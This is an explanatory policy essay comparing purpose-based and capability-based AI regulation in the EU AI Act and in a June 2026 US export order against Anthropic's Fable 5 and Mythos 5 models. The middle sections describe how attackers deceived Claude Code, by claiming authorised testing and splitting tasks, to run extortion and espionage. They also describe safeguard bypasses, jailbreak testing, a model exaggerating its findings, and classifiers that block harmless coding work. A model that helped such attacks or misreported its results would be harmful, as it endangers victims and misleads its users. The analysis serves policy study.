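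The letter-writing product is lightly regulated, and the company's main duties for it concern transparency, such as labelling text as AI-generated. The ranking product is high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists CV-sorting software for recruitment among the high-risk uses. Once the relevant rules apply, the company will have to manage the product's risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works, assess whether it complies and monitor it after sale.

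The transcription product is close to the boundary of the high-risk category. Under draft guidelines the Commission issued in 2026, transcribing interviews or formatting documents may fall outside that category, but software that ranks candidates or influences their scores probably will not, according to VinciWorks' *EU publishes landmark high-risk AI guidance as compliance clock resets*.

These distinctions make sense for the harm that legislators had in mind. Someone can miss out on a job because of a biased ranking, while a badly written letter usually does much less damage. But if the underlying model can also find security flaws in software, it has that ability in all three products, and a regulator learns nothing about it by sorting the products by purpose.

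The company also writes the description on which its product's classification depends. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* tells companies to start from the intended purpose "as specified by the provider". A customer who turns the letter-writing product into a recruitment tool may become responsible for it as a new provider. The original company would normally have to help with documentation and testing, but not if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its product into a high-risk system. The Act's concept of reasonably foreseeable misuse doesn't fill this gap, because it mostly governs how providers of high-risk systems manage risks, not whether a system is high-risk.

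### An idea of harm from earlier scandals

General-purpose models already existed when the Commission made its proposal in 2021. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a leading language model with no particular intended purpose, in June 2020. But the Commission had said in a February 2020 policy paper that risk should depend on the sector and the intended use, and it kept that approach in the proposal. In *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, Boine and Rolnick (2023) attribute this to path dependence, meaning that earlier decisions constrained later ones.

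They also argue that legislators based their idea of AI on two scandals. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending, was biased against Black defendants. In 2018 it emerged that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used people's Facebook activity to target political messages at them. Both relied on fairly ordinary statistics, and the harm came from the data and from how people used the results. The Commission's definition of AI changed over the same period, from systems that act with some autonomy to achieve goals in 2018 to software made with any of a list of techniques, including statistical ones, in 2021.

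The changing definitions support this account, though they cannot show what individual officials were thinking. If Boine and Rolnick are right, familiarity with AI weakened the proposal even though AI had already caused harm by 2021 and the Commission did not assume it was safe. The known harms all came from particular uses, so the Commission wrote a law about particular uses. A record of small harms can draw attention away from a larger danger, much as a record of no harm can.

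### From early warnings to ChatGPT

In August 2021, during a public consultation on the draft, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, warned that the proposal did not address AI that cut across its categories. Others gave the same warning. That November, Slovenia, which was chairing the Council of EU governments, suggested that general-purpose AI might need separate treatment. France took over as chair in 2022 and developed the idea.

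In a September 2022 industry letter, companies opposed duties that would apply to general-purpose AI regardless of its use. EU governments nevertheless agreed late that year that providers of general-purpose systems should have some obligations.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the governments were settling their position. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed more detailed duties for the underlying models, and negotiators reached a deal in December.

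Boine and Rolnick wrote in 2023 that, after ChatGPT's release, policymakers realised there was a significant gap. Uuk disagrees, arguing that the problem was already known and ChatGPT only made it politically impossible to ignore. He works for the Future of Life Institute and helped shape these provisions, so he has an interest in showing that the institute's warning was correct. But the Slovenian and French proposals came before ChatGPT, which supports his account. ChatGPT's release explains the extent of the final duties better than it explains their existence.

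Scrutiny rose because hundreds of millions of people were about to have access to a general-purpose model, which most of them would use for harmless things. No attack or disaster prompted the change. This is evidence against the idea that civilian popularity always makes officials relax. However, ChatGPT was new in 2023 and had no long record to reassure anyone, so the episode is better evidence of the effect of sudden visibility than of familiarity.

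### What the model rules require

The final Act has two levels of duty for general-purpose models. To decide whether a model is general-purpose, the Commission looks at whether its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and whether it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Providers of general-purpose models must document the model, give other companies the information they need to build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models have to do only the last two.

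Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as risk that is specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities" and that can spread widely and significantly affect the EU market. The effect can come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to, for example, public health, security or fundamental rights. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the recorded capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.

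The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from 2025, put the cost of training a model that large at tens of millions of euros. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens would need

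6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it would need 1.02 × 10²⁵, and the presumption would apply, although the two models would probably be about equally dangerous.

A provider whose model reaches the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, or within two weeks of learning that it will. This can happen before training ends, because companies plan their computing power well in advance. The provider must then:

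- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks, including those that arise during development;
- record and report serious incidents;
- protect the model and the computers that hold it from intruders.

Open-source providers are not exempt from any of this. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as having systemic risk, based on factors such as its test results, number of users and access to tools.

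The definition of high-impact capabilities compares a model with its competitors rather than with a fixed level of danger. Suppose the best model of 2026 could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. By 2028 it might be far behind the leading models and no longer meet the definition, although it would be just as helpful to an attacker. The training compute threshold can also change. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as of July 2026, still gives 10²⁵, but requires the Commission to change the number when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. If the Commission chose 10²⁶, a model trained with half that amount would no longer be presumed to have high-impact capabilities, even though its abilities had not changed.

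The Commission accepts that the set of models with systemic risk may change, partly because society may adapt to more advanced AI. Adaptation would be a good reason to relax scrutiny if defenders had, for example, repaired the flaws an older model could find, but not if people had merely become used to the model. The Act's definition does not distinguish between these cases, so the Commission should check which has happened before it raises the threshold.

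### Purpose for systems, capability for models

The Act now uses both intended purpose and capability as tests. A model is the trained program, and a system is a product built with it. The rules for a system depend on its context of use, while the European Commission says the rules for a model apply "regardless of what is or will be its ultimate use".

If the company in the earlier example had trained its own model above the threshold, it would have to evaluate that model for dangerous capabilities even if it sold only the letter-writing product. If it also sold the product that ranks applicants, it would have further duties for that product. A company that licensed the model and sold the ranking product would generally have only the duties for high-risk systems.

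AI agents can fall under both sets of rules. According to European Commission guidance, an agent may be a high-risk system, and the autonomy or tool use of the model behind it can decide whether that model is designated a systemic risk.

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban considers both intended purpose and capability. A provider breaks the law if it sells a system intended for this use, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and whose design or capabilities make such output foreseeable and reproducible without significant modification. For users, only their purpose matters. Legislators wrote the rule after people had misused image generators on a large scale. A ban based only on purpose would have let a provider avoid it by describing its product as a photo editor.

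### Transition rules

The Act treats AI that was already on the market differently from AI that came later. The amending regulation of July 2026 and the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from FPF, a privacy think tank, give the following dates.

| Already on the market | Before | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Mark their output by 2 December 2026 |
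| High-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products | Nothing, unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The same dates | Comply by 2 August 2030 in any case |

The two-year period for models looks like ordinary legal practice. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* reports that the period was meant to give suppliers time to adapt. A company that trained a model in 2023 may not have kept the records that the Act later required, and would need time to reconstruct them. The period also ends on the same fixed date for all suppliers.

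The extra time for older models is not a reward for good behaviour either, since a model first sold in July 2025 gets the same deadline as one that people had used for two years. It probably has only a modest effect on dangerous capabilities, because companies replace their leading models frequently and any new model released since August 2025 has to comply from the start. What counts as new is open to some argument, since the Commission has said that different stages of a model's development are not different models.

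The exemption for high-risk systems is much more generous, because it has no end date for private customers. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, as saying that a hiring system sold before December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" unless somebody substantially alters it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the provision a loophole and warned that it encourages companies to sell their riskiest systems early, since those carry the most obligations.

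This exemption does not depend on a clean record either. A hiring system first sold the day before the deadline would qualify with no record, while one with ten harmless years of use would lose the exemption if it were redesigned. The exemption also gives companies more than they need to adapt. The AI Act lets a manufacturer keep producing an old design under the old rules indefinitely, whereas EU product law usually applies to each unit when it first goes on sale. Legislators could have set a date for the exemption to end for private customers, as they did for public authorities.

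The result still favours familiar products, and it gives companies a reason not to improve an old system, because a significant change would bring that system under the Act.

### The rules in late 2026

The Commission proposed the amending regulation on 19 November 2025 to fix problems with implementation and reduce the burden on companies, according to Niestadt (2026) in *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Most of the technical standards whose lateness helped to delay the high-risk duties are still missing. The European Parliamentary Research Service reports that European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and, as of October 2026, had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

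The guidelines on classification were late too. Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the Commission missed a February deadline and released a draft for consultation on 19 May 2026. The Commission's website still described them as a draft in September.

The amendments did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains. Those duties have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order a provider to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. The capability rules, which legislators added late, therefore already apply, while most of the purpose rules at the centre of the original proposal do not yet apply.

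One likely reason is that the model rules are easier to administer. They place their heaviest duties on a handful of companies. Most of these have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply, though Meta refused to sign. The purpose rules cover thousands of products in fields such as education, banking and border control, and each field needs its own guidance.

Lobbying may also have contributed. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, found that 69 percent of the Commission meetings they examined in 2025 were with business groups and 16 percent with non-governmental organisations. These figures measure access and cannot show that the Commission would have kept the original dates without the lobbying.

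### Objections to both tests

Critics disagree about whether the purpose test is too weak or too strict. Boine and Rolnick think it is a poor basis for regulating models with no specific purpose, and compare adding general-purpose AI to the Act to fitting a square peg into a round hole. CEE Legal Matters asks who should be responsible when a customer uses a general-purpose system for something high-risk, since the original provider may not know about the use and the customer may not understand the model.

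By contrast, Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, published on the legal website Verfassungsblog, that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments only provided more time. She writes that most of the problems lie in the law's design. Both criticisms can be right, because a company selling a simple CV-sorting program may have to produce a lot of paperwork while the purpose test misses a much more dangerous capability in a writing aid.

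The industry's 2022 objection to the capability test was partly reasonable, because a developer cannot foresee everything its customers will do, and duties that ignore use also burden harmless products. The final Act partly meets this objection by giving developers of most general-purpose models only documentation and copyright duties. The objection is less persuasive for the most capable models. A developer may not know which customer will attempt a cyberattack, but it can find out whether its model would help, and it is better placed to do so than any customer.

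The Act's use of training compute as a proxy for capability is easier to criticise. According to a recital reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Yet the Act also anticipates that the compute threshold will become outdated as better algorithms let developers achieve the same capability with less compute. The Commission concedes that smaller models may pose systemic risks through their reach or the software built around them. Specialised biological models can be risky at a small fraction of the threshold, and many may not be general-purpose models, in which case the Commission cannot designate them.

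A company can measure compute before a model is finished, and cannot change it by marketing the model differently. Compute is a reasonable basis for deciding which models to test first, but not for leaving smaller models untested. The Act's coverage of dangerous capabilities therefore depends heavily on how readily the Commission uses its power to designate models. A panel of 60 independent experts can alert the Commission to models it has missed, but only if the panel knows they exist.

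## AI coding agents and the June 2026 US order against Anthropic's models

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer can find out before training ends what duties a highly capable model will bring. The US had no equally predictable rules in June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models that had been released three days earlier. Both were general-purpose AI agents with exceptional programming skills. Older coding agents stayed on sale, although criminals and spies had already used them in attacks and nobody had publicly documented an attack with the new models.

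### From programming aid to attack tool

Companies sell coding agents to help programmers. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, can read and edit programs and run commands on the user's computer. An intruder needs to do much the same things on someone else's computer.

In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data and demand money in return for not publishing it. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude Code searched for vulnerable systems, helped to break into them and analysed the victims' finances to work out a ransom. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000. Another criminal used Claude to write ransomware and sold it for $400 to $1,200. According to Anthropic's summary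 of the same cases, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), this seller could not have made the software work without Claude.

A more automated campaign followed in September 2025. Anthropic attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes. Claude also exaggerated its findings and reported passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

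In both campaigns the attackers lied about their purpose. The extortionist told Claude Code that the work was authorised security testing. The espionage group claimed to work for a legitimate security firm and split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic had built the product for programmers, and the attackers claimed to be defenders, so neither the product's intended use nor the users' stated purpose gave any warning.

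Anthropic banned the accounts, notified victims and improved its detection, but it kept selling the tool. It argued that defenders needed the same abilities, and said its own investigators had used Claude to analyse the evidence. Misuse extended beyond a few famous cases. Anthropic later studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

By September 2026 the attacks had become more autonomous. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group's AI agents tested its malware against security software and, if the malware was detected, rebuilt it until it no longer was. In a separate case, criminals used AI agents to do nearly all the work of breaking into a software provider and taking data belonging to about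 200 of its customers. Anthropic concluded that the sophistication of an attack was no longer evidence of the attacker's skill.

These reports are valuable because few outsiders can see how people misuse a commercial model. But Anthropic wrote them about its own product, and it can describe only the attacks it noticed. The reports are also better evidence of what attackers did with Claude than of what they could have done without it. The 2025 espionage group relied mostly on free, widely used security tools, and some of its intrusions might have succeeded without Claude, given more people and time.

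### The decision to withhold Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public, citing what it had done in tests. The model had found thousands of flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for strong security.

Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave it to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let them find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use.

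Years of mostly ordinary programming with earlier models did not reassure Anthropic about this one. The company could see how much the model's abilities had grown, and it expected some users to exploit them because people had already exploited weaker models. Despite restricted access, unauthorised outsiders reached the model in April using information from a data breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

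Anthropic still hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once it could block their most dangerous uses, and it tried to do so two months later.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to set up a three-part system.

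1. Agencies would develop classified benchmarks of AI models' advanced cyber abilities, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA would decide which models qualify, after consulting other officials.
2. Developers could volunteer to let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before they planned to release it to other trusted partners.
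3. The government and the developer would choose those partners together, so that defenders of critical infrastructure could use the model early.

A draft in May allowed the government up to 90 days of access, but some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The threshold depends on capability, so it applies equally to a model sold for office work and one sold for security testing if both are equally good at finding and exploiting flaws. But developers are to consult the government about models still under development, and the order provides no equivalent review for models already on sale. This favours older products much as grandfathering would, although the order does not formally exempt them.

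If the benchmarks were published, attackers could learn which abilities worry the government most, and developers could train their models specifically for the tests. But because the benchmarks are secret, outsiders cannot check whether officials treat equally capable models alike. This became the central complaint in the dispute that followed.

Under the order, nothing in its section on frontier models authorised mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic under export law. This did not contradict the order's wording, which limited only that section, but it made the new system look less voluntary. The system did not have to be ready until 1 August, but several sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic that the company's next release would be the first test of the order (Fox Business' *Trump admin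 says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

### One model in two forms

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. It described them as "two configurations" of one model.

The main difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests and answers. If a classifier flagged a Fable 5 user's request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the user received a notice. Mythos 5 users could get answers to the cybersecurity requests. In early data, Opus answered requests in fewer than 5 percent of Fable sessions. In the rest, according to Anthropic, Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

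A capability evaluation of the underlying model would therefore give the same result for both products. Fable 5 was safer only as far as its safeguards worked, and an inspector had to know what the model could do and how hard the safeguards were to bypass.

Anthropic had some evidence on the second point. With the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of offensive cyber tasks, though the testers had not tried to evade the safeguards. Testers in an external bounty programme did try, and in more than 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak (a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour). The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic published that result and warned that preventing such jailbreaks altogether was probably impossible.

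Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, said the company was releasing Fable 5 because it now had more confidence in its safeguards. The company also had commercial reasons to hurry. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public just over a week earlier.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

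On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns about Anthropic's new model, Fable 5, with senior officials. Amazon's researchers had found a way of wording requests that got the model to do some security work its safeguards should have blocked. Jassy raised the concerns even though Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Amazon may have run the tests because the White House asked for its opinion, or on its own initiative, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (Nolan, 2026).

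Officials and Anthropic spoke several times on Friday 12 June, and they disagree about what happened. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the president, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything. The source said officials gave no details in the first call and asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes.

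Anthropic received an export order at 5:21 that afternoon. The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, placed controls on both models, covering every destination outside the United States and every foreign national inside it (Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026)), including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

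Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials also reportedly suspected that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* said it was unclear how the White House knew or which organisation was involved. Anthropic said officials had not mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the bypass.

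The law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the order was the first known use of US export controls against a particular AI model. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Rozenshtein explained that Commerce had probably used its power to impose a licence requirement by letter, without public consultation. He found the legal authority plausible but doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software.

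*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), an 18 June letter to Lutnick, said this new use of export law raised important questions for the whole American AI industry. By then Anthropic's engineers were meeting officials in Washington.

The government began easing the restrictions on 26 June. Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were now in place for certain trusted partners, and let listed organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence. Their foreign employees could use it too, as could Anthropic's (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 took longer because the Pentagon and the NSA still had to approve it, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). Commerce lifted the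 controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public | Project Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 to 30 June | Nobody | Approved US organisations |
| From 1 July | The public | Approved US organisations, with talks about adding others |

In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set out what it had promised the government:

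- to give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards;
- to tell officials quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of bypasses. The promise of early access depends on a model's abilities, regardless of its intended market, and resembles the system in the executive order. But the published terms do not specify what test result would lead officials to object, or how a company could challenge an objection. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) concluded that the government's role in evaluating new models remained unsettled.

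### What Anthropic and the officials disagreed about

Anthropic argued that the bypass had revealed no special capability. After the order, it tried to reproduce Amazon's results with less capable models. Several, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. Amazon's evidence also included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. All eight older or rival models that Anthropic tested could produce it, including Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model.

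In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It argued from marginal risk that recalling one model does little to stop an attacker if other models offer the same help. It also argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so a rule that any such weakness justifies a recall would stop nearly all new releases.

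That number helps show how disruptive a recall would be, but is not evidence of safety. The model had been public for three days, which is too short for a benign deployment history. Anthropic based its safety case on its tests and on the comparison with other models.

Officials were more worried about the abilities that the safeguards restricted. Sacks described the safeguards as the barrier between a consumer product and the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. He argued that a bypass that let someone operate a cyberweapon was serious almost by definition. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because their abilities did not exceed those of Mythos.

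Anthropic found no difference between the work that Amazon had got out of Fable 5 and what older models could do, but officials were comparing older models with everything the underlying model could do, and that difference was large. Which comparison matters depends on whether someone could have widened the bypass to reach more of the model's capabilities.

The public evidence favours Anthropic on that point, though most of it comes from the company. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic denied this and named the models that had matched Amazon's results, while the officials quoted in the press offered no test results. The government let Fable 5 return with a new classifier aimed at the technique in Amazon's report, which also suggests the problem was narrow. According to Anthropic, government testers agreed that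 both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

Officials still had some reason to worry. A narrow bypass shows that a safeguard can fail, and someone might have found a broader one later. But Anthropic had acknowledged this risk when it released the model. The British institute's partial progress towards a universal jailbreak was more relevant to this danger than anything in Amazon's report, and it was public on 9 June. Anthropic says the US government also helped test the safeguards in the weeks before the release. Officials could have raised the general risk then, before customers began to rely on the model.

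The order was also poorly matched to the problem. It was based on nationality, which makes some sense if the concern is foreign intelligence services, but much less if it is a faulty safeguard, since American criminals can use a bypass too. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted that the ban covered cyber defenders in allied countries, and that every organisation on the list of 26 June was American. A British member of parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable.

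Politics makes the officials' motives harder to judge. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused contract terms allowing the military to use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order, while Sacks denied that it was connected to the earlier dispute. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a former Trump adviser who could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, and a security researcher who thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product as a munition.

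### Why the older models stayed available

Officials may have left the older models, Opus and GPT-5.5, alone because people were used to them, so the same behaviour looked alarming only in a new product. Anthropic's tests give this explanation some support, because the older models could also do what had worried officials. Opus 4.6 had no safeguards that blocked cyber requests.

Officials may instead have acted because the new model was much more capable overall. An official gave this reason at the time and said any future model that reached the same level would have to go through the government before release. There was good evidence of a large gap in capability, including Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 in the browser experiment described earlier.

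Criminals had used Claude Code's older models to extort hospitals, and spies had used them to break into government agencies, while Fable 5 had no documented victims. A clean record therefore cannot explain how officials treated the older models, since deployment history would have given officials more reason to restrict those models than Fable 5. Familiarity might still have made officials less concerned, because people can get used to a product despite reports of harm. But no official is on record as saying that the older models were safe because people had used them for longer.

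On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners that the government had approved, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. This suggests that officials were wary of powerful new models in general, not only Anthropic's. It can't show whether the power or the newness worried them, because GPT-5.6 was both powerful and new.

Comparing Mythos 5 with an equally capable model that had been in use for longer would help separate the effects of capability and familiarity. Mythos Preview comes close to being such a model. Anthropic told its partners to expect Mythos 5 to be comparable or somewhat stronger in most cases, and said the order affected none of its other models. If so, partners lost Mythos 5 but could keep an older model with similar abilities, which counts against the view that officials followed capability consistently.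 It is also only weak evidence that familiarity lowered scrutiny, because Mythos Preview was just two months old and few people had used it. Officials were most likely reacting to a particular release and did not review every equally capable model.

Capability explains the choice better than familiarity does. It also made sense to leave the older models alone because their abilities were already widespread. An attacker who lost access to Opus 4.8 would have switched to GPT-5.5, and one who lost both could still have used Kimi K2.7, which an order to an American company could not reach. Officials had also cited foreign availability when they relaxed controls on encryption. This argument was weaker for Mythos 5, which had few close substitutes in June 2026.

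However, scrutiny focused on the most capable model can miss harm done with older ones. Anthropic's September report covers attacks the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In the cyber cases, attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the new safeguards work, because Fable 5 had been public for only about two months by the end of August and Mythos was available only to vetted users. The cases are much stronger evidence that older models are good enough for serious crime. Developers and officials should therefore keep improving the safeguards on older models as attackers learn to use them, even if withdrawing those models would achieve little.

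### The cost of the new safeguard

To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Some of these false alarms are deliberate. Many security questions are neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous, so Anthropic leaves a margin for error by having the classifier also block requests that are probably harmless. A minor bypass may therefore unlock only answers to those requests. Even before the dispute, Fable 5 had a wider margin than any of Anthropic's earlier models, and many users had complained about it.

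Anthropic did not say how many more harmless requests the new classifier would catch, but even a small increase could affect many programmers. If programmers started 10 million sessions a day and the classifier wrongly interrupted one more in every 200, there would be 50,000 extra interruptions a day.

The interruptions are less of a nuisance than outright refusals because Opus 4.8 takes over. A programmer fixing a simple bug may hardly notice the switch, but someone repairing a large, complicated program loses more because Fable 5's advantage over older models grows with the length and difficulty of the task. Security defenders probably lose most, because their normal work resembles an attacker's. CyberScoop expected the change to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defensive security.

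The security benefit of blocking this technique was probably small. Anthropic had found in its own tests that Opus 4.8, the model that now receives the blocked requests, could find the same flaws. The classifier may still be worthwhile if it makes it harder for attackers to move from a minor bypass to a serious one. But that benefit is uncertain, while false alarms interrupt programmers every day. Anthropic has said it will keep refining the classifier to reduce them. It should also publish how often the classifier interrupts harmless work so that outsiders can judge whether the security benefit justifies the disruption.

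## Two US rules on purpose: pathogen research and gaming chips

The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models applied regardless of how customers were using them. Two other sets of US rules have made exceptions for dangerous capabilities with a harmless purpose. For years, research that could make a virus or bacterium more dangerous was exempt from a special review if its aim was vaccine development or disease surveillance. The current pathogen policy has no such exemption. Export controls on fast computer chips still exempt some chips made for video games, but only those below a set speed.

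### Vaccine work and the 2017 framework

Scientists sometimes alter a pathogen to learn how it might evolve or to develop a treatment. The altered version could escape by accident, or someone could misuse it. In January 2017 the White House science office (OSTP) told agencies that fund such work to set up reviews, in its *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms*. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) responded with its *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017).

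The framework applied to "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". A potential pandemic pathogen is one that would probably spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death. It counted as "enhanced" if somebody had increased its ability to spread or cause disease. When a funding agency reasonably expected a project to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen of this kind, specialists from across the department had to review the project before it received funding. Their eight criteria included requirements that the benefits justify the risks, that no safer method would work equally well, and that the laboratory could cope with an accident.

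Surveillance, including sampling and sequencing, did not need this review, and neither did activities associated with developing and producing vaccines. The definition of an enhanced pathogen excluded both, so even if vaccine researchers made a pandemic pathogen spread more easily, the result did not count as enhanced.

Suppose two laboratories make the same change to the same virus, one to develop a vaccine and the other to study evolution. Only the second would have needed the department's review, although the virus would be equally dangerous if it escaped from either.

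The exclusion for surveillance probably mattered less than the one for vaccines. Collecting and sequencing samples doesn't normally change a pathogen, and the framework already left out pathogens found in nature. But vaccine developers do modify pathogens, for instance to get strains that grow quickly enough for production.

The framework does not explain why it excluded this work. Officials may have thought a special review was unnecessary because vaccines have saved many lives. But they could also have worried about delaying a vaccine during an outbreak, which would have been a good reason even if vaccine research had no track record. The exclusion is therefore weak evidence that a benign history lowered scrutiny.

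### The advisory board's case against blanket exclusions

In February 2022 the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which had recommended mandatory DNA screening in 2006, to review federal policies on risky pathogen research. On 27 January 2023 the board unanimously approved draft recommendations that included ending both exclusions, as Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported in the New York Times.

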